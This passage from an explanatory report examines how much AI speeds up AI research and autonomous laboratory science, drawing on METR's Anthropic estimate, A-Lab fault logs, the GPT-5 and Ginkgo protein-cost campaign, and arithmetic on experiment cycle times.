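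This estimate is observational, because Anthropic's progress could not be compared with what it would have achieved without AI over the same period. The total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

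Doubling overall progress would mean that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in the study.) Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If methods normally contribute s to the growth rate and computing contributes c, then doubling the total without extra computing requires methods to contribute 2s + c. This is 2 + c/s times their normal contribution, or three times if the two contributions were equal.

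Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, if computing power stays fixed, the rate of progress in methods grows with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. By the same formula, a chemistry laboratory whose agents did ten times as much thinking with the same instruments would advance only about three times as fast.

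The estimate also covers people working with AI on research that runs mostly on computers. It does not distinguish between what agents learned from their own experiments and what Anthropic gained by giving its staff newer models. It is therefore better evidence that AI speeds up AI research than that any particular agent improves itself.

Whether the acceleration continues depends on r. Lifland and colleagues expect it to continue, and they now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their detailed model of AI progress and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required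 a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Before the METR study, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November.

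## Records from working laboratories: speed, cost and human labour

More computing power can speed up research that runs on computers, but a physical laboratory also needs working robots, supplies and people to look after them. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that makes ceramic powders. After midnight, robots mix, bake and scan samples with nobody in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting powder runs out, work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a chat message, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

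Operating records show how often this happens, what the work costs, and how many cycles an agent gets to learn from.

### Eighteen months at A-Lab

Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) put A-Lab's capacity at 100 to 200 samples a day. *AlabOS* (2024), a paper on the software that runs the laboratory, reports more than 3,500 samples in about a year and a half, an average of six or seven a day. On the busiest day, researchers submitted 149. During the 17-day campaign of 2023, A-Lab ran about 21 recipes a day. The overall total does not show whether the low average was due to broken robots, equipment being rebuilt or a lack of anything new to test.

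The software also logged its faults. It could recover from some by trying again or asking a person for help, while others ended the task.

| Task | Times run | Had a fault | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and mix powders | 333 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Heat in a box furnace | 403 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Heat under a controlled gas | 27 | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Grind the product | 2,818 | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Measure X-ray diffraction | 2,658 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
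| Hand over for storage | 2,574 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Over 18 months, this amounts to about 280 faults, or one every two days, and 84 failed tasks, or about one a week. Both rates are low per task, but each sample has to go through five tasks. If faults are independent, a sample heated in a box furnace has a 14 per cent chance of at least one fault and a 7 per cent chance of a failed task. One failure can also affect many samples, because up to eight share a furnace.

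A-Lab's software recovered from about three quarters of the faults in grinding and diffraction, for which programmers had written 26 recovery routines. They had written only three for weighing and box-furnace heating, and the software recovered from 15 per cent of the heating faults and none of the weighing faults. The developers expect fewer failures as they add more routines. A-Lab may therefore become more reliable every year because its staff learn from the faults, and someone who saw only the falling failure rate could wrongly conclude that the system itself was learning.

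The log includes only faults that the software detected. It omits silent failures of the kind that the monitoring system in *AEGIS* (2026) is designed to catch in pipetting robots. Even a suspicious result can be hard to classify. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent ran chemical reactions overnight and received a result about once an hour. The first reported yield was exactly zero, although the analysis had passed its checks. Either the reaction had made no product or the software had missed the product's signal. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) recommends that laboratories record valid negative results, unreliable measurements and equipment failures separately.

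People also have work to do when nothing goes wrong. At A-Lab, the last step is for an operator to put each finished sample into storage. Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*, call such work "care", which includes scheduling equipment, preparing and cleaning up experiments, restocking supplies and dealing with errors. They argue that it limits the variety of experiments an automated laboratory can run and how many it can run at once. They propose a laboratory that tracks its own state and supplies and adapts when something changes, but this is still a design concept.

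Laboratory staff can restart a program remotely, but a dropped vial has to be physically picked up. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for fixing such faults remotely with a robot arm, which operators steered with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. The researchers staged three faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a fallen vial. Operators tended to finish sooner when they used separate keys to tilt the arm than when they controlled every movement with one knob. The study was small. Remote repair still takes a person's time, but it could save a trip to the laboratory.

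### Six rounds in six months

A much larger campaign shows that a busy laboratory may complete only a few cycles. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make protein more cheaply in a cell-free mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria). In six months the robots filled 480 plates and tested 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

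All this work took only six rounds. A reaction incubates for about 20 hours, but a round took a month on average, partly because each contained 32 to 146 plates. GPT-5 therefore received a lot of data but had only five main opportunities to revise its designs in response.

During the experiments, people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and supplies, but they did more to improve the process itself. GPT-5 wrote in its first-round notes that identical reactions gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40 per cent of the average on some plates. Staff changed several stock solutions, tested them by hand and brought the median spread down to 17 per cent. After the third round, they also introduced a new DNA template and a better way of making lysate. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper containing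 the 698-dollar recipe. Results were much better in the fourth round than in the third.

This record shows that the arrangement is feasible and what kinds of labour it needs, but it can't show why the results improved. GPT-5 may have learned from its earlier experiments, but the better materials, the new tools and the published recipe could also explain the jump. To find out, the researchers could have run the fourth round twice with the same materials and tools, once with a copy of GPT-5 that had no access to the earlier results. That round used 48 plates, so repeating it would have made the campaign a tenth larger.

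The 40 per cent saving has a similar weakness. The figures for the older recipe come from its publication, not from a test alongside the new one. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90 per cent of that recipe's cost. Smith and colleagues assumed the same prices for both but made their own lysate, so some of the saving may come from better lysate. The price per gram also covers only the reaction's ingredients, not the robots or staff.

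OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* argues that reagents become the limiting cost when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, which summarises an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive Jason Kelly, says that people, space and equipment now account for 95 per cent of research costs, and that automation would raise the share spent on reagents to 90 per cent. If each experiment used the same reagents as before, it would then cost one-eighteenth as much. Kelly claims a smaller gain, ten times as much data per dollar, but his company sells this kind of automation.

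### Faster than what?

Sisson puts A-Lab at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but such figures depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, report this as a speed-up of about 40 times, based on an estimate that a person needs half a day per experiment. *Infrastructure First* (2026) gives about ten reactions a day as a practical upper limit for a chemist doing organic synthesis, which would reduce the robot's speed-up to about nine times.

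The robot handled 16 samples in parallel and finished a batch about every four and a half hours. A person who needs half a day for one experiment gets a first result just as soon. The robot's advantage came from running 15 more samples at the same time and from working at night.

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected speed-ups from many other studies and company reports, including these:

| Work | Before | After | Speed-up |
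|---|---|---|---|
| Making 20 related compounds | 120 hours by hand | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| A protein engineering project, including shipping delays | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 |
| The same project with continuous operation (projected) | 6–12 months | 1–2 weeks | 15–50 |
| Producing data at a commercial cloud laboratory (company's figures) | 3 months | 24 hours | 90 |
| Publishing research done at that laboratory (company's figures) | 1.96 years | 1 year | 2 |

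The last two rows show how a ninetyfold gain in one step can shrink to a twofold gain for the whole project.

A different measure counts experiments instead of hours. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define the acceleration factor as

number of experiments the reference method needs / number the learning program needs,

where both have to reach the same result. Across published studies, the factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The reference method was usually random sampling, which is a weak competitor. Only 7 of the 33 factors came from two real experimental campaigns, while the others relied on old data or computer models.

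Human experts are harder to beat. In one study, 50 chemists and an optimization program separately chose conditions for the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program was ahead on average. In another study, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while the program needed ten.

Several groups have proposed fuller reporting. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) suggests recording the longest run without human help and the number of commands completed during it. Researchers at NC State would add precision and the amount of material used, among other measures. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) also proposes reporting the length of each batch, the number of devices working in parallel, and the cost of failures and repeated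 attempts. With these figures, a reader could tell whether a laboratory had become faster or had only added equipment. *Return on Experiment* (2026) points out that the usual measures, such as the best yield, don't show how much a laboratory learned for the resources it used.

### The arithmetic of a 48-hour cycle

Suppose that each cycle takes 48 hours, of which the agent spends 2 on planning and the laboratory spends 46 on physical work. If planning becomes ten times faster, the cycle takes 46.2 hours, and the speed-up is

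48 / 46.2 ≈ 1.04.

The laboratory would complete about seven more cycles a year, on top of 182. Even instant planning would add only about one more.

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole projects:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + incompressible time.

Their example is a 36-month biomedical project, with 24 months of mental work (such as reading, analysis and writing) and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting time that nobody can shorten. If AI made only the mental work 100 times faster, the project would take 12.2 months, a third of the original time. This gain is far larger than in the 48-hour cycle because mental work takes up two thirds of the project but only 4 per cent of the cycle. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior researchers, who put mental work at 73 per cent of their own projects. Faster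 thinking can therefore speed up ordinary research a great deal at first, but it helps much less once software does most of the planning and analysis.

Running experiments in parallel gives more data per cycle but does not shorten the cycle. A hundred plates can test a hundred enzymes in 48 hours. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, four tests take eight days however many plates are available. For example, the agent may need to know whether heating permanently damages the amylase before it can choose the next test.

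An agent can sometimes avoid waiting for each result by having the laboratory run every possible follow-up test at once. If each test has two possible results, a sequence of three dependent tests becomes seven tests run together. A sequence of ten becomes 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, which would need eleven 96-well plates. This works only if the agent can list every follow-up test in advance, so it is little help when a result is unexpected.

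Choosing better experiments helps in a different way, by reducing the number of cycles. If a project needs 30 cycles in a row, an agent whose better judgement matched the median acceleration factor of six would reach the same result in 5.

| Change | Cycles | Hours per cycle | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| Planning ten times faster | 30 | 46.2 | 58 |
| Physical work twice as fast | 30 | 25 | 31 |
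| Better choice of experiments | 5 | 48 | 10 |
| Better choice, but planning ten times slower | 5 | 66 | 14 |

In a slow laboratory, an agent should therefore think for as long as it takes to choose well. Getting better at designing experiments would also help far more there than thinking faster. However, the sixfold reduction is optimistic, since most published factors compare a program with random choices.

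Adesiji and colleagues found that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of variables, and their simulations suggest that choosing experiments well matters more when only a narrow range of conditions gives good results. The advantage over random sampling is usually greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. It then shrinks, because a laboratory that will test most of the possibilities gains little from choosing their order carefully. Noisy measurements greatly increased the number of experiments needed in the most complex simulations, so a more precise instrument can sometimes save more time than a better agent.

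### Where practitioners see the bottleneck

Ross King, who built Adam and Eve, expects AI to make science much faster and cheaper. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that machines can already do each part of the work and that the main problem is integrating the parts. He thinks people are still better at practical laboratory skills and at recognizing important questions. He told Wik that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities.

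The Harvard-led review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) puts more weight on the quality of feedback. In biomedicine, unlike in mathematics, feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy, so an agent may wait weeks for a result that only partly answers its question. The review also leaves scientists to choose the experiments and has AI track which results bear on which hypotheses.

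Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck. Agents now produce ideas easily, but in most fields laboratory work still limits the speed of research, because cells take time to grow and reactions to finish. The interviewers also note that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields.

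People who work closely with the machines often blame failures on more ordinary problems. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) concludes that autonomy fails more often because of physical problems, such as clogged dispensers, drifting instruments and ageing reagents, than because of a slightly weak optimizer. The University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium considers robotics a critical bottleneck because robots still have trouble handling transparent and fragile labware. These are judgements from experience, but A-Lab's log gives them some support, since it shows a fault every two days.

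Much of the 46 hours of physical work may be compressible. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials laboratory that cut the heating time for its samples from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. Simulation can replace some experiments and rule out poor candidates before others are run. More laboratories can work on independent questions at the same time, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated facilities. But a second laboratory does not shorten a series of tests that each depend on the last, and faster robots do not make cells divide sooner. If mental work in the 36-month project became 100 times faster and the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including 3 months of biological waiting.

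Miniaturization allows more experiments with the same reagents, but results from a tiny well may not hold at a larger scale. Smith and colleagues searched mainly in 384-well plates, then retested promising mixtures in 2-millilitre tubes, where reactions probably get more oxygen. The mixture that turned out cheapest in tubes yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre there but only 0.29 in the plates, the lowest plate yield among the six best mixtures.
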